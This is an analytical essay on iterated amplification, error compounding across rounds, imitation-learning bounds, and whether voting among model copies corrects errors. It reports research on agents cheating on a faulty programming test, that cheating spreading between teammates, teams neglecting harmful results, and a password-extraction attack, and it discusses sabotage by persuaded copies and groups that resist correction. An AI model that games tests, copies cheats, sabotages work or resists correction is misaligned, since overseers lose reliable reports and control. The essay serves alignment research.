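Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared two teachers for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems. One teacher was the same model after further training by trial and error, and the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to it. The other teacher had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than the first, but the student didn't improve at all. In a second test, the larger teacher taught the model that had already had the extra training, which scored a little below it. That model fell back to about where it had been before the extra training.

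Benchmark scores were therefore a poor guide to which models could teach which others. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and know something the student hasn't already met in training. The successful teacher met both conditions because it was an improved version of the student. This somewhat favours iterated amplification, whose composite is also made of copies of the student. But the successful teacher was improved by trial and error with a reward, whereas amplification relies on a person who splits questions and combines the answers, and the results may read very differently from the student's own answers.

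When a student and teacher were badly matched, training the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation worked better throughout training than on-policy distillation alone. The researchers also had the teacher take over the student's unfinished solutions. The teacher's advantage in accuracy was 0.37 after 1,000 tokens but 0.02 after 16,000, which suggests that even a strong teacher can do little with a long piece of reasoning that has already gone wrong. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) found that students did consistently better when training stopped using the teacher's scores at the point in each answer where the scores became less useful.

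Two other methods adjust the target to suit the student. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds an artificial teacher by adding α times the difference between two weaker models to the student's own starting model. If α is small, the student has little to learn from the new teacher, and if it is large, the teacher's predictions become distorted and drift away from the student's. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) addresses a problem that Christiano would recognise, that distillation discourages a valid solution when the teacher would have preferred another. It weights each of the teacher's actions by how much that action would help this student succeed. Under such a rule, the robot would get little credit for starting a three-second stack that it can't finish.

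### One jump or several?

This evidence supports keeping the teacher close to the student, though closeness depends on more than ability. The evidence for a chain of small steps is weaker. The teacher-assistant experiments show small gains on picture classification, mostly under a point, and the language-model studies mostly vary the teacher rather than the number of steps. None of these studies used a large tree as the teacher.

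Small steps also don't require the loop. Engineers with a large tree could first train a model on questions that need one level of splitting, then on two levels, and so on up to six. At 100,000 questions a level, labelling all six levels would take about 123 billion calls, only about a ninth more than the 111 billion needed to jump straight to the deepest level. Every label would come from the full tree, so the model's own mistakes would never get into its training data. The loop takes only 6.6 million calls, but it has to build each new teacher from a student that already makes errors.

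X's size limits it on either route. But if its training has rewarded good answers, X may fall short in a more useful way, because it can then look for the best answer within its ability instead of trying to copy the teacher's.

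## How fast do errors grow from round to round?

Chantiel preferred a single large amplification partly because errors would compound in the loop, and reliability would fall exponentially with the number of rounds. Christiano had already acknowledged in 2016 that repeating amplification naively could bring the chance of failure close to 1, even if it started exponentially small. But a single large amplification has the same problem, because a large group of imitators has many chances to go wrong in one round.

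### The worst case

Let δ be the chance that a newly trained model gets a question wrong when its teacher got it right. Assume for now that the human splits questions and combines subanswers without mistakes, and that one wrong subanswer always makes the final answer wrong. In the first round, round zero, X learns to copy H working alone, so its error rate is e₀ = δ.

In round one, H sends b subquestions to this X. Each reply is wrong with probability e₀, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most b·e₀. A new X then learns from the composite's answers and adds its own copying errors, up to δ. The same happens in every later round, so in the worst case

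eₙ = b·eₙ₋₁ + δ.

Substituting each round into the next turns this into a sum:

eₙ = δ(1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ) = δ(bⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

The sum in the first pair of brackets is the number of pieces of work behind one answer, or the size of the tree that X stands in for. Here are the error rates with three subquestions per question and a copying error of 0.1 per cent:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
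|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work behind one answer | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 | 364 |
| Error in the worst case | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 12.1% | 36.4% |
| Error if mistakes are independent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 11.4% | 30.5% |

If mistakes are independent, an answer that depends on N pieces of work is right with probability (1 − δ)ᴺ. By this formula, 67 per cent of answers would be wrong in round six and 96 per cent in round seven. The worst-case estimate passes 100 per cent in round six, so it is no longer informative. With ten subquestions per question, it passes 100 per cent in round three.

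Copying alone adds little error. If each round lost only 0.1 per cent of what the previous round got right, X would still be right 99.4 per cent of the time after six rounds of copying. Branching adds much more, because X in round five replaces 364 pieces of work, all of which have to be right. So Chantiel is correct that the error can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. But the work behind each answer grows just as fast, and the error per piece of work stays at 0.1 per cent.

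### The same work without the loop

One large amplification could answer the same question with a tree of 364 imitators, each of which goes wrong with probability δ. If δ is 0.1 per cent and a single mistake spoils the answer, the tree fails up to 36.4 per cent of the time. The loop has no more parts that can go wrong than the tree does.

| Scheme | What can go wrong behind one answer | Error in the worst case |
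|---|---|---|
| One large amplification | 364 imitators | 36.4% |
| Iterated amplification | 364 copied pieces of work | 36.4% |
| Single distillation from a tree of imitators | 364 imitators and one copying | 36.5% |
| Single distillation from a tree of real people | One copying, plus anything the people get wrong | 0.1%, plus the people's own errors |

Chantiel's claim therefore holds only for the last scheme, and nobody could collect the training data for it. At ten minutes each, 364 people would need about 61 hours of work to answer one question, so 100,000 training questions would take about 3,000 working years. The six-level tree from the example on cost, with its 1.1 million pieces of work, would take about nine million working years. The 0.1 per cent error rate is also optimistic for such a large jump. In this example, though, the jump could go wrong a third of the time and still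 do better than the loop's worst case.

Replacing the human with H′ makes the loop a little worse than the table shows. The tree contains only the imitators' errors, while each piece of work in the loop can contain both an imitator's error and a copying error. If the two are equally likely, the loop's worst case is twice the tree's at every depth. Both worst cases still grow about threefold with each extra level.

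If the imitators choose their answers partly at random, running the tree again may avoid a mistake, whereas X's mistakes are in its weights and come back whenever someone asks the same question. This affects how well voting and other repairs work.

### When some mistakes don't matter

A wrong subanswer often does no harm. Someone choosing between two transport designs that differ in cost by £200 million can get one maintenance bill wrong by £20 million and still choose correctly. In the shortest-path puzzle, H often rejects a bad suggestion after comparing it with a better one. When adding eight numbers, however, both subtotals have to be right unless their errors cancel.

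Let s be the share of wrong subanswers that spoil the result. The recurrence becomes

eₙ = b·s·eₙ₋₁ + δ.

Each round now multiplies the old errors by bs instead of b. If bs is below 1, the error rises towards a ceiling. At the ceiling, a round leaves the error unchanged, so e = bs·e + δ, which gives

e = δ/(1 − bs).

If bs is above 1, there is no such ceiling, and the errors keep growing until most answers are wrong. At exactly 1, each round adds δ. With b = 3 and δ = 0.1 per cent as before, the worst cases are:

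| s | bs | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16% | 0.22% | 0.24% | 0.25% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 17% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 36.4% | over 100% |

In the top row, reliability barely falls after the first few rounds, even by round ten. Near the threshold, however, a small change in s can make a large difference. The error levels off at 1 per cent when s = 0.30 but never levels off when s = 0.36. It is hard to tell from the first few rounds whether the error will level off, so the small losses over five levels in the 2018 shuffle puzzle are weak evidence about twenty levels.

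The threshold also depends on how many subquestions people split each question into. With ten, s has to be below 0.1. Suppose a task has 1,024 smallest pieces and s is 0.4. Splitting in two over ten levels keeps the error under 0.5 per cent, while splitting into 32 over two levels allows almost 18 per cent. With a split into 32, s would probably be lower because each subanswer matters less. Engineers could measure s by corrupting one subanswer at a time and recording how often the final answer goes wrong.

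### What the recurrence assumes

Although the table counts rounds, the errors depend on how deep a question is. If the loop runs for another ten rounds on questions that need only two levels of splitting, their worst-case error stays at 1.3 per cent, because X's answers still rest on the same 13 pieces of work. The error grows only when each round takes on questions that the previous round couldn't answer. The shortest-path puzzle is an exception, because H asks X the same question in every round, so old mistakes on it can lead to new ones.

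The recurrence also assumes that X is as accurate on the subquestions H asks as on its training questions, which may fail when H asks new kinds of question. Suppose that in each round 2 per cent of the subquestions are of a kind X was not trained on, and that X gets half of those wrong. With b = 3 and s = 0.2, these subquestions make 0.6 per cent of answers wrong in every round, six times as many as copying does. The error then levels off at about 1.7 per cent instead of 0.25. A system meant to exceed human ability will ask new kinds of question all the time, so this source of error could easily matter more than δ.

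Assuming a constant δ is also optimistic, because X stays the same size while its teacher's answers probably get harder to copy. If δ doubled every round, the error would at least double every round too, even if s were close to zero.

Finally, using s this way assumes that mistakes are accidental. An accidental error in a figure for waiting times could be of any kind, so it has a fair chance of doing no harm when the person combines the replies. A component trying to mislead the person would choose mistakes that do harm, and s would be close to 1 for those.

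### Mistakes over one long run

Plain imitation has no rounds, but its errors still accumulate over a long task. For example, a program that learns to steer from recordings of a human driver has few examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because the driver stayed near the middle. One mistake puts the program in a situation it has hardly seen, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of this the total extra error can grow with the square of the task's length.

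The recurrence explains the square if we set b to 1, since each step of a long run depends on only one earlier state. Let ε be the chance of a slip at any step, and let s now be the chance that a program that is off track at one step is still off track at the next. The chance of being off track after t steps is at most

eₜ = s·eₜ₋₁ + ε.

If the program never recovers, s is 1 and eₜ is tε. Over a task of T steps, this adds up to at most εT(T + 1)/2 mistaken steps. If ε is one in a thousand, that is at most about five mistakes in 100 steps and about 500 in 1,000 steps. Without compounding, there would be about one mistake in 1,000 steps.

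Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound as T²ε and note that in some problems the loss does grow this way. A simple example is a program that writes alternating 0s and 1s by looking at its last digit and writing the other one. After one slip, every digit is wrong until a second slip corrects the sequence. If the program slips once in a thousand digits, a formula the paper quotes for sequence prediction gives, on average, 4.7 wrong digits in the first hundred and 284 in the first thousand.

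If the program can recover, errors grow much more slowly. With s below 1, the chance of being off track never exceeds ε/(1 − s), so the total over T steps is at most Tε/(1 − s), which is proportional to T. A program that has a one-in-ten chance of getting back on track at each step would make at most about ten mistakes in 1,000 steps. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small if an expert can soon get the car back to the middle of the road, but it can be as large as T if the car has gone over a cliff.

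However, the ε in this bound is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, which a recording of the expert doesn't cover. To cover them, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The program drives, and the expert says what they would have done at each point. Engineers add these corrections to the data, train a new program on everything collected so far, and repeat. The number of repetitions needed grows roughly in proportion to T. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

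DAgger is also a loop, but its teacher never gets stronger, so more rounds make the copy more reliable while the demonstrator's skill remains the limit. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to language models. For plain imitation over very long periods, it is hard to find an expert to give the corrections, because no human knows what a copy of Joe should do in its nine-hundredth year.

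### Does the square really hold?

Recent theory is kinder to long imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training from fixed recordings with no corrections, using the score that language models use, which penalises the learner for giving a low probability to what the expert did. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the learner's expected loss compared with the expert is at most roughly

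R · log|Π| / n.

R is the most a run can be worth, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task, T, doesn't appear in the formula. If every step is worth one point, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof compares whole runs. The learner and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert is the same whether we follow the learner's run or the expert's. Training on the expert's runs keeps that chance small, and after a departure the learner can lose at most R. The older bound treats the error per step as fixed, but longer demonstrations contain more examples. If one rule governs every step, the learner can use all the examples to learn it, and its error per step falls as demonstrations get longer. If it has to learn a separate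 rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows with T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

In the experiments, imitators were trained to copy a simulated walking robot and a program playing the Atari game BeamRider, on tasks of different lengths. Longer tasks were no harder to imitate, and in BeamRider they were slightly easier. Results for small text-generating models were similar, though less clear.

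These results rest on conditions that people may not meet. Humans don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and when an expert's behaviour varies, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss small can again grow with the square of T, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues also assume for their main results that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, they show that having an expert correct the learner during training brings no general improvement for policies that use one rule throughout. The practical benefits of methods like DAgger may therefore come partly from cases where no candidate matches the expert.

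The length of the demonstrations is a bigger obstacle to imitating researchers. The bound depends on the number of recordings that last as long as the task, and long recordings are scarce. If engineers train a copy on ten-minute recordings and run it for a year, the longer task doesn't provide more examples, so the quadratic bound applies again.

Using short-lived copies would also help with this. One copy that works for 1,000 steps and never recovers once it goes wrong could make up to 500 mistakes, while ten copies that work for 100 steps each could make about 50 in total. But this works only if each copy starts on track, and it won't if the notes it receives contain a mistake that it doesn't notice.

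The loop can also need a lot of training data. In the earlier worked example on computation, each question has ten subquestions and the tree has six levels. If every subanswer matters, keeping the final error under 1 per cent requires a δ of about one in 111 million. Suppose X reaches an error of 0.1 per cent after 100,000 questions, and its error then falls in proportion to the number of examples, the rate in Foster and colleagues' best case. X would need about 11 billion questions per round. The loop would then make more than 700 billion calls, over six times as many as it takes to label 100,000 questions with the full tree. Iteration saves computation in such a deep tree only if people can split questions so that most wrong subanswers don't make the final answer wrong.

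### How long AI systems stay on track

Some evidence on long runs comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, horizons would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

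The tasks suit the comparison, although these systems aren't pure imitators either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR wants tasks that people can't easily divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A tree of short-lived workers would struggle most on those tasks.

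METR's time horizons for GPT-5 also allow a rough test of whether slips become more likely as a model works longer. The horizons, as tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* when they came out, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. If fatal slips happened at a steady rate, a model that completed 137-minute tasks half the time would complete 44-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. If slips became more likely the longer the model worked, the 80 per cent horizon would be longer than 44 minutes, and about 78 minutes if their rate rose in proportion to the time. The actual horizon was 25 minutes, so GPT-5's success rate fell more slowly with task length than either pattern predicts.

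OpenAI's October figures for its research agents follow the same pattern. If errors occurred at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. The agents succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours, so they should have succeeded on about 21 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, but they managed 35 per cent. However, staff may not have given them the long tasks that looked hopeless, which would raise that figure.

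One reason for the slower decline is that many failures depend on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Random errors adding up over a task don't explain why a model fails every time at one task and never at another of the same length. In a tree or a loop, such consistent failures would put the same wrong subanswer into every attempt.

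The horizons are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon lies in this range, so a slight change in its success rate could move the horizon a long way. The comparison with steady slips is therefore only suggestive. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. The horizons' doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

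AI systems can handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company figures that they reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends would suggest tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that an expert in a field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders whom METR times, so part of the gap comes from how each group measures task length.

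Eighty per cent success is far too low for most trees. Suppose each piece of work is a nine-minute task with a 20 per cent chance of failure. Even with three subquestions per question and s = 0.2, errors level off only at 50 per cent. Much shorter pieces should be more reliable, but METR doesn't report horizons at 99 per cent success, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. An error rate of 0.1 per cent is ten times stricter than 99 per cent success.

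## Can errors be corrected between rounds?

Engineers can build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by running each calculation three times and taking the majority result. In 2016 Christiano proposed a similar fix for iterated amplification, called reliability amplification. Several copies of a model work on one question as a group, which should fail less often than a single copy. Designers could then alternate between steps that make the model more capable but less reliable and steps that do the reverse. The fix works well if the copies make different mistakes, but there is a lot of evidence that they often make the same ones.

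### Three copies and a vote

Suppose a copy of the model fails with a small probability ε. Christiano was mainly concerned with copies that turn against the people they work for, but the arithmetic is the same for ordinary mistakes. Three copies discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each copy then marks every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random from those with the most approvals.

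If each of three copies is faulty with probability ε, the chance that two are faulty and can outvote the third is only about 3ε², or 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. Exactly one faulty copy is much more likely, at about 3ε. If the system then picked a proposal at random, it would pick the faulty one a third of the time and fail with probability ε, as a single copy does. The gain therefore depends on how well the two sound copies recognise good proposals. If they always do, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε². If they do only slightly better than chance, a vote lowers the rate by a modest factor and designers have to repeat the vote.

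Now suppose the human splits each question into ten. Voting on each subquestion cuts the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent, and combining ten subanswers raises it to at most 0.3 per cent. Without the votes, it could reach 10 per cent. The next model adds its own copying errors, so the worst-case recurrence for errors becomes

eₙ = 3b·eₙ₋₁² + δ.

Squaring the old error helps a lot when that error is small. With ten subquestions and a copying error of 0.1 per cent, the worst-case error bound without voting passes 100 per cent in round three. With voting, it levels off at 0.103 per cent, nearly all of it from the latest round of copying. The bound levels off whenever the copying error δ is below 1/(12b), which is 0.83 per cent for ten subquestions. Voting requires the composite to make 31 calls per question instead of 11.

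### When does the loop make net progress?

Voting also costs capability, because copies that spend time arguing and criticising each other have less time to think. Christiano wrote the trade-off with four quantities. Capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. Reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Undoing the damage of one capability step takes log(R′)/log(R) reliability steps, each of which costs Δ. The loop gains overall if Δ′ is larger than this total cost, which gives Christiano's condition:

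Δ′/log(R′) > Δ/log(R).

If we measure capability in levels of splitting, Δ′ is 1, and R′ is 10 when there are ten subquestions. A vote that cuts the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent has an R of about 33, so the condition holds as long as the vote lowers capability by less than about one and a half levels. Christiano thought the condition was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

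If voting squares ε, it works better as ε gets smaller. If each vote uses two levels, it has to cut the failure rate more than a hundredfold, which it does once ε is below a third of a per cent. But Christiano called squaring the best case, since sound copies will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal. The person's own mistakes and the learning procedure also limit how low the failure rate can go.

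### Where the comparison with computers fails

Three computers that add the same numbers should get the same total, so a vote can catch an error by one of them. But many questions put to an AI have more than one good answer. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking among them at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on which to use, a vote can't single out the bad one, and the group fails 1 per cent of the time however many copies there are.

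One way around this is to have copies judge an answer instead of producing matching ones. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had six checkers vote on each answer and generated a new one if too few approved. On a mathematics problem where the model gave in to a user who insisted on a wrong answer, failures fell from 62 to 15.6 per cent. In a test where an attacker tried to extract a password, they fell from 22 to 3.2 per cent. A majority vote among the original mathematics answers would probably have increased failures, because most of those answers were wrong. The checkers helped because they approved 73 per cent of right answers and only 21 per cent of wrong ones.

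Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule. If a checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, an accepted answer's odds of being right are β/α times what they were before. Further checkers multiply the odds again, but only if their errors are independent. Watts and Sokol's method similarly requires some good answer to be more likely to be approved than any bad one. They concede that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous.

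Tasks made up of many decisions pose a different problem. Suppose three copies each have a plan for a project, and the group votes for one copy's first step. If only that copy understands its plan, the other two can't take over when that copy later fails. Christiano proposes that the copies write a joint plan that any of them could continue. That may be hard, since the players in the relay experiment struggled to pick up work from each other's notes.

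The scheme also assumes that the copies have roughly equal abilities. A much cleverer faulty copy might not get its own proposal through, but it could tip the vote between the other two proposals towards one whose flaw the other copies can't foresee. Christiano says the scheme "fails outright" against a powerful adversary.

### Errors that all the copies make

The example with ten subquestions looks much worse if a fifth of the errors are shared by all copies. Of the original 1 per cent, 0.2 is shared and 0.8 is independent. Voting reduces the independent part to about 0.02 per cent but does not reduce the shared part, so about 0.22 per cent survives. The next amplification raises the failure rate to 2.2 per cent. If a fifth of the errors are shared in every round, the rate rises to 5.3 per cent and then about 16 per cent in the next two rounds, even before counting new copying errors.

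More voters wouldn't help much. A second round of voting would only reduce the surviving 0.22 per cent to 0.20 per cent. In Christiano's condition, R would be about 4.6 for the first vote and 1.1 for the second, so a second vote wouldn't be worthwhile even if it reduced capability very little.

When errors are small, each round multiplies them by about b × c, where b is the number of subquestions and c is the share of errors that all copies have in common. With ten subquestions, c has to be below a tenth for errors not to compound. The limit is looser if some wrong subanswers do no harm. If only three in ten spoil the result and c is a fifth, the multiplier is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and errors level off.

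Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in a comment on Christiano's proposal. If a model is very likely to fail on certain questions, voting makes it fail on them even more often. An average failure rate of 1 per cent can hide very different patterns:

| Where the failures fall | Average failure rate after a three-copy vote | Worst case after combining ten subanswers |
|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 1% of the time | 0.03% | 0.3% |
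| A tenth of questions fail 10% of the time | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| One question in 50 fails half the time | 1% | 10% |
| One question in 90 fails 90% of the time | 1.08% | 10.8% |

In the bottom row, a vote raises the failure rate on the hard questions from 90 to 97 per cent. GPT-5's consistent failures in METR's tests fit this pattern.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could usefully combine three identical agents. Christiano replied that the proposal counts a copy as sound only if it behaves well on every input. Shah wondered why such a copy would still have a small chance of failing. If a model's good behaviour doesn't depend on the input, it isn't obvious why it would occasionally go bad, and if it does depend on the input, voting is the wrong fix.

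### Security amplification

Christiano's essay *universality and security amplification* uses copies of Christiano as an example. One day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to do harm, and a large group can contain that. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. Security amplification means combining copies into a group that is harder to attack in this way than any single copy.

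The idea is to split a question so finely that no copy ever sees the whole attack. In another essay, Christiano imagines an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy could receive only a pointer to a sentence and ask other copies about it, each of which has read a single word. The group could work out the sentence's meaning without any copy reading the whole phrase. The copies could also word their messages partly at random, so that an attacker couldn't easily get one of them to write the phrase.

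Christiano needs a measure of complexity to say when splitting a question makes it safer. Suppose a person makes up questions at random, and half the time does this by making up a question and then picking one of its subquestions. If μ(Q) is the probability of arriving at question Q, then the complexity of Q is −log μ(Q). "When did this happen?" is simple because it could be a subquestion of many larger questions.

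With N subquestions per question, a subquestion is simpler than the original if the chance that it came from that particular question is below 1/(2N), or 1/32 for N = 16. If every split simplifies the question, and all the simplest questions are safe, then no one ever sees the whole of an attack that would work on one person. Repeating the process should make the simplest successful attack increasingly complex.

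Engineers could test whether the simplest questions are safe. Christiano estimates that ten people could try about two million questions a year, and that deliberately looking for weaknesses would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. At those rates, the ten people could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions. Christiano felt fairly safe relying on a set of 100 million questions to contain no attack, but not on a set of 10³⁰.

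Splitting questions this finely also sacrifices some human abilities. Someone translating a French sentence without seeing all of it will do it badly, and after enough splitting the group may know only how to consult a dictionary. Christiano also says that even if every person in the group means well, the group may not behave well. One person might ask what the user wants and another which action best achieves it, which could produce a system that pursues its guess about the user's wishes and resists correction. In a later note, Christiano wrote that this kind of splitting can't work on its own, though the basic approach still seemed plausible.

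### Do copies of a model err independently?

Recent experiments have measured how much copies have in common. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 freely available models to estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. They collected 2.51 million answers and measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. The number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth is

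N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.1. Averaging thirty reduced the error by 1.7 per cent in the median model, whereas answers with no shared error on any question would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

On any single question, the copies' answers behaved like independent draws, but they were scattered around the wrong number. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within a team by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. A person combining the answers after the debate would have seen a confident consensus that was no more accurate than the answers before it.

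*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls the tendency to repeat the same mistake bias, and inconsistency variance. Voting reduces variance. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only estimation, using models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the correlation between attempts may be lower for larger models or other tasks. But even a much lower correlation limits what voting can do. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which reports lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Telling the voters to use different strategies didn't solve the problem.

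Using different models helps only a little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, while equally skilled independent judges would have reached about 94 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when errors occur together, the failure rate stays above zero even in a very large committee.

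*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), however, describes a system that successfully corrected errors while solving a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in over a million moves. The system voted on every step and threw out suspicious answers before counting. A few steps needed far more votes than the rest, which suggests some shared error, but not enough to defeat the voting. Voting should work best on tasks like this one, where each step is tiny and has one right move. The result supports splitting tasks very finely when designers know how to do it, but it is weaker evidence about questions that need a judgement at each step.

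In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the same concern to AI systems that do safety research. The agents share weights, training data and a training process, so their papers may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a new model. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten miss it would be about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all miss the flaw if it is false. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5 per cent.

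Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing schemes for supervising AI by splitting tasks, including iterated amplification, have no good way to combine evidence of this sort. They did not test this experimentally, but voting can't estimate how far the subanswers depend on each other. Someone has to make that estimate, and it may also be wrong.

### Copies that talk to each other

In Christiano's scheme, the copies talk before they vote. Discussion lets sound copies explain why a proposal is bad, but it also exposes them to the faulty copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effect of such exposure. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which a program could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report tasks they couldn't complete.

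Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Among agents who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

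Suppose each sound copy that sees a faulty proposal adopts it with probability q. If one of three copies is faulty, only one other has to adopt its proposal to give it a majority, so the group fails about 3ε × (1 − (1 − q)²) of the time, where ε is the failure rate of a single copy. If q is above 18 per cent, the group does worse than a single copy. If q were 34 per cent, as it was for agents who saw a rejected cheat, a 1 per cent failure rate would rise to 1.7 per cent. Vaid's agents had an impossible task, which makes copying a cheat unusually tempting, so the real q could be far lower. Designers could avoid the risk by having the copies answer separately before they see each other's work.

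Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Honest warnings also helped, particularly before the system accepted the cheat. After acceptance, 82 per cent of agents still cheated despite a warning. This matters for the loop because each round trains the next model on one team's accepted answers. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that gets into a training set does lasting harm.

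Teams can also fail when every member does its part properly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept costs low, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was only 3 points.

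The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix harmful results they found, because these lay outside their assigned part. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent with the authority to fix any part of the system.

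All the models came from Anthropic, and the same explanation fitted the news task less well. Still, voting on subanswers can't repair this kind of failure, because all ten subanswers may be correct when nobody has asked whether the combined plan is safe. In amplification, the person or H′ at the top has to ask that, and sees only what the others report.

### Fresh data from people

Designers could also collect new human data in every round. The 2018 training loop already collects some to keep H′ up to date. If a reply looks odd, the person can ask again in different words, and H′ can learn to do the same.

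Engineers can find some errors without a person checking each answer, by giving X new questions and comparing its answers with those of the composite that taught it. Where the two differ, X has usually copied badly, and the composite's answer can go into the training data. This takes only eleven calls per question, but it can't reveal mistakes that the composite also makes.

A person who answers the question independently can find shared errors that survive voting. People also make shared mistakes, but fewer. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, errors that survive voting are rare. If X has a shared error on one question in 500, people have to check about 1,500 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. At ten minutes each, that takes 250 hours per round, which is feasible.

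Correcting the error is harder than finding it, because the model has to learn something general from a few examples. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to adjust the models' estimates, which removed their overall tendency to guess too high but not the errors specific to each question. Human data is therefore more likely to repair a general habit than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Researchers training models on their own output have also tried filtering and voting between rounds.

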